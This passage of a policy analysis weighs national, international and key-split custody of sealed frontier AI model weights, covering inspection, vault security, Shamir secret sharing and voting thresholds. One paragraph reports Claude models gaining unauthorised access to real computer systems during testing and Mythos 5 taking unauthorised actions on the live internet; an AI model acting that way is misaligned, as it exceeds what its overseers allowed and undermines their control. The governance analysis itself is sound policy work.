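Inspection also loses value when people can recreate the dangerous item being guarded. Researchers at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000 and published the work in 2018. Falling training costs could similarly let people reproduce a sealed model, which would weaken the case for elaborate security after some years.

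### A company or a government as the holder

A government agency would usually have better guards than a company, as well as secure buildings and vetted staff. It could also classify the work, which would make spying harder but would also hinder inspectors. A company is easier to inspect, and its staff can resign or talk to journalists. But a company can go bankrupt or change owners, so the government would need a plan for taking over the vault.

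Who holds the model matters most when the government itself wants it opened. A minister can secretly order an agency's staff, whose job is to obey, to open it, whereas officials first have to persuade or compel a company, which takes time and may become public. Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 suggest how much protection this gives.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic would need a licence to export the models, transfer them within the country or make them available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter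 arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

The department had fairly regularly used private letters of this kind to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The order lasted 18 days. The department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable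 5*.

In the other dispute, by contrast, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic objected to their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic by letters dated 3 March 2026 that it was a supply chain risk, the first such designation of an American company. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department excluded Claude models from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. In May, government lawyers were defending the designation while officials looked for a way to adopt Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

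The court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Another federal judge had ruled against the government over a parallel designation in August, and that ruling remained in effect. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

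Neither action gave the government Anthropic's weights, so both are imperfect evidence about seizure. The June order shut models down, but a government would need other powers to open a sealed one. Still, the order shows that a letter can change what a developer does with its models within hours. The designation shows that a government can punish a company for keeping restrictions it dislikes, and that the courts may allow it. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the appeals court ruled more than six months later. Even a ruling in half that time would come far too late to stop someone from copying the weights.

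The two cases also support leaving the weights with a company. Anthropic announced the June order on the day it arrived, which would have given a foreign inspector reason to check every seal. An order from a minister to a government laboratory might have stayed secret for years. A company can't give this warning if the law forbids it to speak, so the agreement should require each state to let its developers tell inspectors about any official order concerning a sealed model.

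The June order also treated giving a foreign person access to a model as an export, even inside the United States. A similar order might require a licence before a Chinese inspector could examine equipment at an American vault, or before a developer could move its drives to the registered site. The host could then stop an inspection without touching the seal and say it was only enforcing its export laws. States would need to exempt inspectors and agreed transfers from these laws before the agreement took effect.

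### Detecting an opening without preventing it

Seals do little to stop a determined host. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003, it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because of the monitoring, the world knew almost immediately. Other states had almost four years to respond before North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, but they failed to stop it.

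The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into parts for a bomb. It allows 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel. Inspectors who detect a theft within that time can give a useful warning. The equivalent time for weights is much shorter. A host with the key could copy the file in minutes and could probably run the model the same day on a prepared cluster nearby. An alarm would reach foreign governments before the model was running, but would leave them too little time to do much.

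Inspectors would therefore get most of their useful warning from preparations made before anyone touches the seal. The table lists signs they could look for. Each has an innocent explanation, and inspectors should worry most when several appear together.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| The host delays visas or asks for fewer resident inspectors | A budget cut or an unrelated diplomatic quarrel | Insist on a minimum number written into the agreement |
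| The government sends the developer a new legal order | Ordinary regulation of its other products | Ask the developer whether the order affects the sealed model |
| Cameras or power fail repeatedly | Ageing equipment | Compare the times with door records and replace the equipment |
| Chips or network cables arrive near the vault | Normal building work | Compare the delivery with the chip register |
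| Engineers who used to run the model leave their current jobs together | A new project or company | Interview them |
| A large cluster stops its declared work without explanation | Maintenance or a fault | Request a challenge inspection |

The clearest warning would be a formal notice of withdrawal. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must disable its large chip clusters or transfer them to a place the council approves. The draft does not cover weights in a vault. A custody agreement should require the departing state to delete its sealed models under supervision or transfer them before its withdrawal takes effect. A state planning to use its model would have little reason to follow that procedure, but skipping it would also be a warning.

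Inspection works best against secret cheating. Seals, cameras, resident inspectors and employees who might talk all make a secret violation more likely to be discovered, and a state may decide that the risk is too high. These measures can't stop a state that no longer cares whether others know from openly taking the weights. Only the consequences can deter it. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on AI facilities. Those threats might deter a small country, but they would be much less credible against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to have over-cap models.

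Some technical measures could help prevent a breach as well as detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a tamper-proof enclosure for monitoring devices that destroys the chip inside if it senses interference. A vault could use the same idea on a smaller scale. The weights would be stored encrypted, with the only key in a device that erases itself if somebody breaks the seal, so the host would be unable to decrypt them.

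Such a device would make false alarms much more expensive, because a faulty sensor could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. With the 20 sensors in the earlier example, the device should erase the key only when several independent sensors agree. The host would also have years to study the enclosure and look for a way around it. Above all, the device works only if nobody kept another copy of the key, and a developer that encrypts its own weights could easily keep one. Rival inspectors could reduce that risk by helping to generate the key inside the device on the day it is sealed. But this step would itself take away the host's power to open the model, and with it much of what made national custody attractive.

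## Handing the weights to an international authority

An international authority would take the sealed weights away from the government most able to open them. A treaty would create the authority, member states would pay for it, and its own staff would guard the vault. But each state would have to give up physical control of its most valuable models to an organisation that also employs its rivals' citizens.

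### Moving a model into the vault

The transfer would start at the developer's site, with the copy that inspectors have already matched to the register. Inspectors would watch a computer hash the file and compare the result with the declared hash. The same computer would then encrypt the file and hash the encrypted version. Vault staff would need only this second hash to confirm that the right file had arrived, so they would never see the weights in readable form. At 1 gigabyte per second, hashing a 2-terabyte model takes about half an hour. Checking the computer would take longer, because a doctored machine could save a hidden copy or keep the encryption key. To reduce that risk, inspectors could pick the computer at random from several identical machines and destroy it afterwards.

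The encryption has to satisfy governments that distrust each other's products. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for AI companies, requires links between secure sites to use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Rival states could adapt this by encrypting the file once with an American product and again, under a separate key, with a Chinese one, so that a spy would have to defeat both.

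The drives should then travel by hand. Thiergart and colleagues also require physical delivery for large transfers of weights between secure sites. Custody adds another reason, because anyone who recorded the encrypted file as it crossed a network could keep the recording for years, until a way to decrypt it turned up. This may be a real risk. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Escorts from both sides could carry the drives in a sealed case while the keys took another route, so that losing the case would be serious but probably not disastrous.

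The developer keeps its own copy until staff at the vault have confirmed the hash. Two copies therefore exist for a day or two, and inspectors should guard the original throughout. They then watch the developer destroy the original and give the developer a receipt with both hashes. The receipt protects the developer if the authority later damages or loses the file, but this procedure cannot detect a copy the developer has hidden.

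Flash drives are a poor choice for long storage, because worn ones can lose data after a year or so without power. Magnetic tape lasts for decades, and its slowness would give guards much longer to notice someone copying a model. A current tape drive reads about 400 megabytes a second, so copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 83 minutes, compared with five minutes from a fast solid-state drive. A thief could still take the cartridge itself, but a count would show that it was missing. Three tapes of each model would be enough to deal with ordinary faults. If each had an independent 1% chance of becoming unreadable in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year would be one in a million.

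### Staff and decisions

Keeping one guard at a post day and night takes about five people. Posting three guards at all times, one American, one Chinese and one from a neutral country, would therefore take about 15 people, plus technicians and investigators.

Using guards of different nationalities makes theft harder, but by less than the number of guards suggests. Suppose an intelligence service has a 1% chance of recruiting any particular foreigner and can order its own citizens to help. If the guards work in pairs, one from each rival country, the service needs to recruit only one person, so its chance of success is 1%. Adding a third guard from a neutral country cuts this to 0.01%, if the two recruitments are independent.

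Vetting these people would be difficult. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without help from their government. An international authority would find it even harder, because American agencies would not share their files on a Chinese applicant with an organisation that has Chinese staff, and Chinese agencies would be just as unwilling to share theirs. The authority would probably have to hire people whom no single government had fully checked, and rely on never leaving anyone alone with the tapes.

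The treaty should also settle in advance who may make each decision. Its rules should make it hard to open a model and easy to report a problem. One possible set follows.

| Decision | Who must agree | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a worn tape or a seal | One inspector from each rival, both present | The tape stays where it is |
| Report a broken seal or a missing tape | Any one inspector | The inspector reports it anyway |
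| Open a model for research or in an emergency | Every state with a model in the vault, and three-quarters of all members | The model stays sealed |
| Delete a model for good | The state it came from, and a majority of members | The model stays sealed |

If every member had to agree before the weights could be opened, a large organisation would often be unable to open them. With 20 members, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing any given request, only about 36% of requests would pass. Some states would welcome that, but states that want the weights as insurance against cheating would often be unable to use them.

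### A vault or a laboratory

An international authority could simply store models, or it could also run them and develop new ones. The best-known plan for an authority that does research is *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks.) A global compute cap would stop everyone except MAGIC from training the most powerful models. In the current version of the paper, Miotti sets the first cap at 10^24 FLOP and describes closed-off facilities, an isolated network and security clearances for staff. The consortium would study how to control advanced AI and maintain an emergency system for halting its development or use. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) adds that member states would share the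 benefits equitably. The draft treaty from the same year does not exempt such a consortium from the cap.

MAGIC would be created to build new models, but it would also be an obvious place to store old ones. It would have a secure site and a legal right to work above the cap, and its researchers could learn more from a sealed model than guards could. However, Miotti would let MAGIC set and revise the cap, which is awkward because the only organisation allowed to exceed the limit would decide how low it should be for everyone else.

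A more basic objection is that an over-cap model is dangerous in anyone's hands. The case for a cap rests largely on the belief that nobody yet knows how to control the most powerful systems. If that is true, a consortium of careful scientists can lose control of one just as a company can. The exemption also weakens the cap politically. Governments can defend a ban that applies to everybody, but once they exempt one group for being responsible, other groups will say they are responsible too. Supporters of MAGIC can reply that somebody has to do the research, and that a single project without competitors can work slowly. That is a fair point, but it assumes that the governments funding the project will accept slow progress.

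The objection is strongest for accidents. The risk of misuse depends on who has a model, but a model can act in unexpected ways under any owner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The models had reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, after testers had deliberately given it access. In all these cases the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, but a research consortium would be doing this kind of testing.

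The objection largely doesn't apply to a vault, because weights stored on tape do nothing. A vault also leaks less, because nobody can distill a model that is not running. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, reported in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models for distillation. MAGIC would not sell access to the public, but visiting researchers could still save its models' answers, and they would learn how the models work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some technical insights can be shared in a brief conversation, and searching researchers as they leave would not find those.

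Developing frontier models would be very expensive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which calls for mid-sized powers to build their own models together, projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Running an old model takes far fewer chips, so cost alone would not stop a vault from gradually becoming a small laboratory. The treaty would therefore have to forbid AI chips on the site. If the members wanted research, they could vote to send one model to a separate laboratory for a fixed period.

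### What the authority adds

Under national custody, the guards obey the host government. An international authority's guards would come from many countries and answer to its director, so no single government could order them to open the vault or keep its opening secret. If the treaty gave the authority immunity, a letter like the one the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 would not bind the guards. A host that wanted the weights would have to send police or soldiers against foreign staff, which is harder to hide than an order to its own laboratory.

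The authority also changes who is wronged when a country breaks a seal. If the United States opened an American model in an American vault, China would protest, and most other countries could treat it as a quarrel between the two. If it raided an international vault, it would be taking something it had promised to every member and perhaps detaining their citizens, so its allies would find it harder to stay out. The treaty could encourage them to act by fixing the penalties in advance, although members would still have to be willing to impose them.

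Against this stands the stronger temptation to hide a copy at home, which could cancel out the gain.

### How secure the vault would have to be

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, provides the usual measure of how secure weights are. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts to list 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

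| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
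| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers |

SL5 is the relevant security level because the most likely thieves would be the world's most capable intelligence services. At SL5, somebody supervises everyone who enters, and guards regularly inspect all devices. Hardware and software come from inside the organisation or from extremely reliable suppliers, and there is no back-up method for recovering a lost key. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an attacker as equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion.

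In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Developers were well short of it in late 2026. Faisal, summarising a *Financial Times* report of 4 December, writes that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But in August, Anthropic had said that its security was not good enough for its more capable models, and that no frontier developer met the necessary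 standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading companies at roughly SL3.

A new agency might protect the weights better than developers do, mainly because its job would be easier. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Developers have to connect their models to the internet so customers can use them, and each connection is a possible way in. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used a stolen access key to run Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, though nobody took the weights. An agency that only stored weights would have no customers and need no network. It could also limit access to a few dozen people, which some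 of RAND's experts considered essential.

However, a national vault would have the same advantages and could also call on its government's security services. An international authority has no security services, so it would have to borrow experts from its members, and every government that helped to design the defences would know where they were weak. Much of the relevant knowledge is American. The building rules in Thiergart and colleagues' draft come from standards for US intelligence facilities, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to secure American AI. If that effort succeeded, the US government might not want to share the results with an organisation that employs Chinese staff.

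A tamper-proof hardware module for protecting weights would reduce how much the authority had to trust its staff, but engineers still have to develop it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and the module ranked eighth in importance.

The authority would also take time to build. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the organisation that enforces it began work in 1997. An authority for weights could be smaller and quicker to set up, but the models would probably spend at least a year or two in national custody first.

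### Spies among the inspectors and outside the building

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how a member state can use an international body to spy. The UN Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying them. It also depended on those governments for intelligence. Iraq was hiding weapons documents and equipment, so UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications with help from several member states.

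In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this arrangement for its own purposes. According to officials they quoted, American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the network that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, also said that the United States had taken over the commission's listening operation. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and UN inspectors did not return for almost four years. Iraq had often accused the inspectors of spying as a way to obstruct them, and the reports made the accusation look justified.

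The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new body, whose inspectors were UN employees. An authority for weights should employ its inspectors directly from the start. It should also buy and check its own cameras, because the cameras were part of the problem in Iraq. Spying would be a greater risk when the authority's teams visited developers to collect models and watch them delete the originals than in a sealed vault, where there would be little to overhear. Direct employment would only partly reduce this risk, because most staff will eventually return home and may then want government jobs.

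The other case is an attack from outside, on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hire car beside its headquarters with equipment in the boot for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. At the time, the OPCW was working on the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught the officers in the act and put them on a plane to Moscow. Russia, a member of the OPCW, denied wrongdoing.

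Keeping the tapes off every network would protect the weights themselves from this kind of attack. But the authority's staff would still send emails about guard rotas, alarm faults and the movement of keys, and attackers could target those. Dutch intelligence stopped the operation against the OPCW, which shows how much an international body depends on its host country. The host's intelligence service would be best placed to protect the authority, but it would also be well placed to spy on it.

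### Deadlock and capture by a bloc

A rule that lets one state keep a model sealed also lets it block other decisions. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. OPCW members got around the veto in June 2018 with a majority vote, 82 to 24, to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. Russia complained that Western states had politicised the OPCW. In November 2023, Russia failed for the first time to win a seat on the Executive Council.

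Russia may have deserved to lose its votes at the OPCW. But a member outvoted at a weights authority would risk more than an embarrassing report, because its rivals could open its best model. Few governments would accept that risk, so a simple majority should never be able to open a model. Majority rule is safer for publishing facts or appointing auditors.

Large members can also put pressure on the people in charge. In April 2002, after a campaign led by the United States, OPCW members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States was the largest contributor, and Bustani said it had threatened to withhold money. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not return. To make such pressure harder to apply,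 a treaty could give the director a single long term and require both rivals to agree to any dismissal. Members could also pay ten years' costs in advance, which would be feasible for a vault but not for a laboratory that needs new chips every few years.

### Every rival's models in one place

Putting all the sealed models in one vault creates a target worth almost any effort to rob. Whether this makes things worse depends partly on whether the parties worry more about losing any model or about losing many. Suppose ten national vaults hold one model each, and each has an independent 2% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 18%, but the chance of losing all ten is negligible. If instead one international vault holds all ten and has a 3% chance of theft, the chance of losing any model falls to 3%. The expected number of models lost also falls,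 but only if thieves take a few at a time. If they take all ten, it rises from 0.2 models a year to 0.3.

 One theft would then give a single government the best models of all its rivals.

If one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the parties should care most about the chance that any model gets out. By that measure, a single vault looks better in this example until its own risk of theft reaches about 18%. If the parties worry more about one state gaining a decisive lead over the others, separate vaults look better. The figures are only illustrative, and the risk to a single vault would probably rise with each model added, because a more valuable target would attract more determined thieves.

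Keeping AI chips away from the vault would slow a thief, and encryption would make stolen tapes useless without the keys. The parties could split those keys into shares held in different countries. These measures would make a quick raid much less attractive. They would not help against a government that had secretly copied the keys on the day of the transfer, or one that took the tapes and waited until it could break the encryption.

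Encryption also does not prevent sabotage. A state with a hidden copy at home would gain if the vault burned down, because its rivals would lose their models and it would keep its own. Storing copies in a second vault in another country would remove much of that incentive, but the authority would have to guard both.

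## Dividing control so that no single state can open the weights

Guards and voting rules protect a sealed model only while people obey them. Divided custody also encrypts the weights, so that nobody can read them without key shares from a set number of states. The mathematics of splitting a key is old and reliable. Choosing the holders is harder, and protecting the weights after the holders have agreed to open them is harder still.

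### How to split a key

The parties encrypt the weights with a random key. They then compute n shares from the key, give one to each holder and destroy the key. Any k shares are enough to rebuild the key, so under a "3-of-5" rule any three of five holders can decrypt the weights. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the geometric fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

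Suppose the key is the number 7 and the parties want a 2-of-3 rule. They count on a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1. They choose a random slope, say 4, and draw a line that starts at the key and rises by 4 at each step. After one step the line is at 11, which is 0 on this clock. After two steps it is at 4, and after three it is at 8. The three parties receive 0, 4 and 8.

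The first two holders can compare their numbers and see that the line rises by 4 in one step. Subtracting 4 from 0, modulo 11, gives them the key, 7. The first holder alone knows only that the line is at 0 after one step. If the key were 1, the slope would have to be 10, and if the key were 2, it would have to be 9. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the parties chose the slope at random, so all eleven keys remain equally likely however much computing power the holder has.

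For a 3-of-5 rule, the parties replace the line with a curve that takes three points to determine, so two holders together learn nothing about the key. A real key is a number of up to 78 digits, and each share is about as long, so it fits on a smart card or a sheet of paper.

The key is exposed when somebody creates it and again when the holders rebuild it, because anyone who controls the computer at either moment can copy it. Threshold encryption can reduce this risk. In the version that Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe, a set number of parties decrypt a message jointly, and any smaller group learns nothing about its contents. Each party applies its own share separately, so nobody has to assemble the decryption key. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on standards for such methods, although Brzuska and colleagues found that cryptographers still define their security in different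 ways. Many of these schemes also depend on mathematical problems that a later discovery could make easy to solve. Shamir's method does not, which is an advantage for shares that may have to last for decades, although the encrypted file is still only as strong as its cipher.

### Splitting the model itself

The parties could instead divide the weights. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each state could hold some of the layers. This is much weaker than splitting the key, because a state with four-fifths of the model can try to train the rest, whereas four of the five shares needed to rebuild a key are useless without the fifth.

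*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured how hard it would be for a thief to rebuild the missing part of a model. The researchers trained image-recognition and game-playing models, replaced part of each with fresh starting values, and retrained each model until it performed as well as before. They reported the retraining needed as a fraction of the original training. A result of 1 would mean that the thief might as well start from nothing, and a result near 0 that the missing part gave almost no protection.

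The number of missing weights mattered little compared with their type and position. Networks with shortcuts that carry information past each layer were easier to complete than networks without them. Today's language models have such shortcuts, so splitting their weights may protect them less. Martic and colleagues also warned that much faster ways of retraining probably exist, so their results show the most protection a split could give.

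Later work on language models gives mixed evidence. *All is Not Lost* (2025) proposes a way to recover when machines fail during training, by rebuilding a lost block of layers from the blocks on either side of it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), researchers found that a model's scores on question-answering tests fell towards chance as they removed more of its deeper layers. A little further training repaired much of the damage. The researchers concluded that this training mended the join between the remaining layers and did not teach the model anything new.

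Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that reasoning is harder to restore after layers are removed. They removed a quarter of the layers from several small models and retrained the rest on a single chip. The models recovered up to about 90% of their original performance on multiple-choice tests, but usually less than 65% on tasks such as writing code or solving maths problems. In an experiment more favourable to recovery, they retrained a pruned Llama model specifically on school maths. Its score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

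A state trying to complete a stolen model would have far more than one chip, so these figures probably overstate the protection. On the other hand, Shrestha and colleagues retrained their models on answers from the intact original, which a thief might not have. One of their methods also removed the least important layers, while negotiators would withhold the most important ones. Still, nobody has shown that a missing layer would stop a government for long, and negotiators have no reason to rely on one when splitting a key is easy and gives complete protection.

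One secure way to divide the weights is to apply secret sharing to every number in the model. Each party then holds a file as large as the original that looks like random noise. The parties can run the model together without ever assembling it by using secure multi-party computation, but this is slow. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that even the best encrypted methods run about 100 times slower than normal, so an answer that usually takes ten seconds would take nearly 17 minutes. That delay might be acceptable for a few carefully chosen experiments, but not for a model that a state needs in an emergency.

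### Choosing how many holders must agree

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of turning hostile, meaning that it becomes willing to open the model in breach of the agreement. A single holder then gives a 10% chance of misuse. Under a 3-of-5 rule, at least three holders must turn hostile. If they do so independently, the chance is about 0.9%:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The terms cover the cases in which exactly three, exactly four and all five holders are hostile, and the 10 is the number of ways to pick three holders from five.

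The same calculation gives the chance of deadlock, in which the parties legitimately want to open the model but too few holders are available. A holder may have lost its share, be in the middle of a coup or refuse. If each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that three or more are missing, which would block a 3-of-5 rule, is again about 0.9%. Other rules reduce one risk and raise the other.

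| Rule | Chance that enough holders turn hostile | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |

The safety gains in the table from adding holders depend on the holders acting independently, which states rarely do. If three of the five holders belong to an alliance that decides as one, and it has a 10% chance of turning hostile, the chance of misuse under a 3-of-5 rule returns to 10%. The alliance can also block any opening by withholding its shares. Even a bloc of two raises the chance of misuse to about 2.8%. Negotiators should therefore count independent blocs before they count states, because five holders from two alliances may be little better than two holders.

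If every holder keeps its share on the same model of smart card, one flaw could also expose all the shares, so holders should use devices from different makers. The weights may carry one layer of American encryption and one of Chinese, in which case the parties would have to split both keys.

Small risks of loss also add up. If each share has a 1% chance of disappearing in any year and nobody checks, about 18% of shares will be gone after 20 years. Under a 3-of-5 rule, there is then about a 4.5% chance that too few shares remain to ever open the weights. The holders can guard against this by each proving every year that they still have a working share. As long as three shares survive, the holders can issue a new set and destroy the old one.

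### Misuse, deadlock and the two-key rule

Experts can misjudge the balance between preventing collusion and avoiding a lockout. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society of cryptographers, split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his part of the key, so nobody could count the votes, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). heise online's *WTF* reports that the society had considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. The society reran the election under a 2-of-3 rule, which survives the loss of one part but lets any two trustees collude.

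Unlike an election, which a society can repeat, a lost model above the compute cap could not lawfully be retrained, so a permanent deadlock would have much the same effect as deleting it.

Two rivals may still insist on a 2-of-2 rule, despite its 19% chance of deadlock. Suppose the United States, China and Switzerland each held one share under a 2-of-3 rule. China would worry that the United States could persuade or pressure Switzerland to help it open the weights, and the United States would have the same worry about China. Any rule that lets others open the weights without one rival's consent makes that rival depend on the loyalty of third countries. Under 2-of-2, each rival can block an opening by itself, and a government that fears its rival's use of a model more than it values its own use will accept the risk of deadlock.

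However, a 2-of-2 rule makes the weights nearly useless as insurance against cheating. If China secretly trained a new model and the United States wanted to reopen an old one in response, China could withhold its share, and the United States could do the same if it were the one cheating. A state that wants insurance needs a rule that lets the others open the weights without the cheater's share, but its rival will distrust such a rule. No choice of k and n removes this conflict, so the parties have to decide what the sealed weights are for before they choose them.

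The two rivals could reduce the risk of accidental deadlock, though not of deliberate refusal, if each split its share among three of its agencies, any two of which could restore it. If each agency had a 10% chance of losing its piece, the chance that at least one rival lost its share would fall from 19% to about 5.5%.

Smaller states might object that a 2-of-2 rule lets the two great powers open a model together and use it against everyone else. The parties could answer this by also requiring any one of three neutral countries to agree. With the same 10% figures, the chance of misuse would fall from 1% to about 0.3%, and the chance of deadlock would rise only from 19% to 19.1%, because all three neutrals would have to be missing at once. Encryption could also enforce more complex rules, such as always requiring the agreement of the state a model came from.

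### Forethought's nine founders

The most concrete published plan for sharing control of model weights between states is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group released in January as a work in progress. It proposes a joint project to build AGI with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt its weights, give a part to each founder and allow decryption only if two-thirds of them agreed.

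The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone. For major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, two-thirds of the votes would be needed and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree. (The draft treaty in the appendix includes only the voting requirement.) Forethought wants the encryption to guard against American defection, for instance if the United States took over the project's data centres after creating AGI.

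The model for this division of control is Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some decisions fell to 8.5%. If the key to the weights were split into shares, countries could hold different numbers of shares to reproduce the weighted votes. The 60-day rule would also require a trusted device with a clock, because the shares themselves do not change with time.

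Under the plan for AGI, no major decision can pass without the United States, because the other members together have at most 48% of the votes. But decrypting the weights takes only two-thirds of the nine founders, so any six of the other eight could do it against American wishes. That would break the project's rules, but the encryption wouldn't prevent it. The United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights, one more than its four allies in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group.

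This might be deliberate, since the encryption is meant to limit American power, but it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept it. The obvious fix is to require the American share, so that opening the weights takes the United States and any five others. The United States could then block every opening, including one its partners wanted because the United States had broken the agreement.

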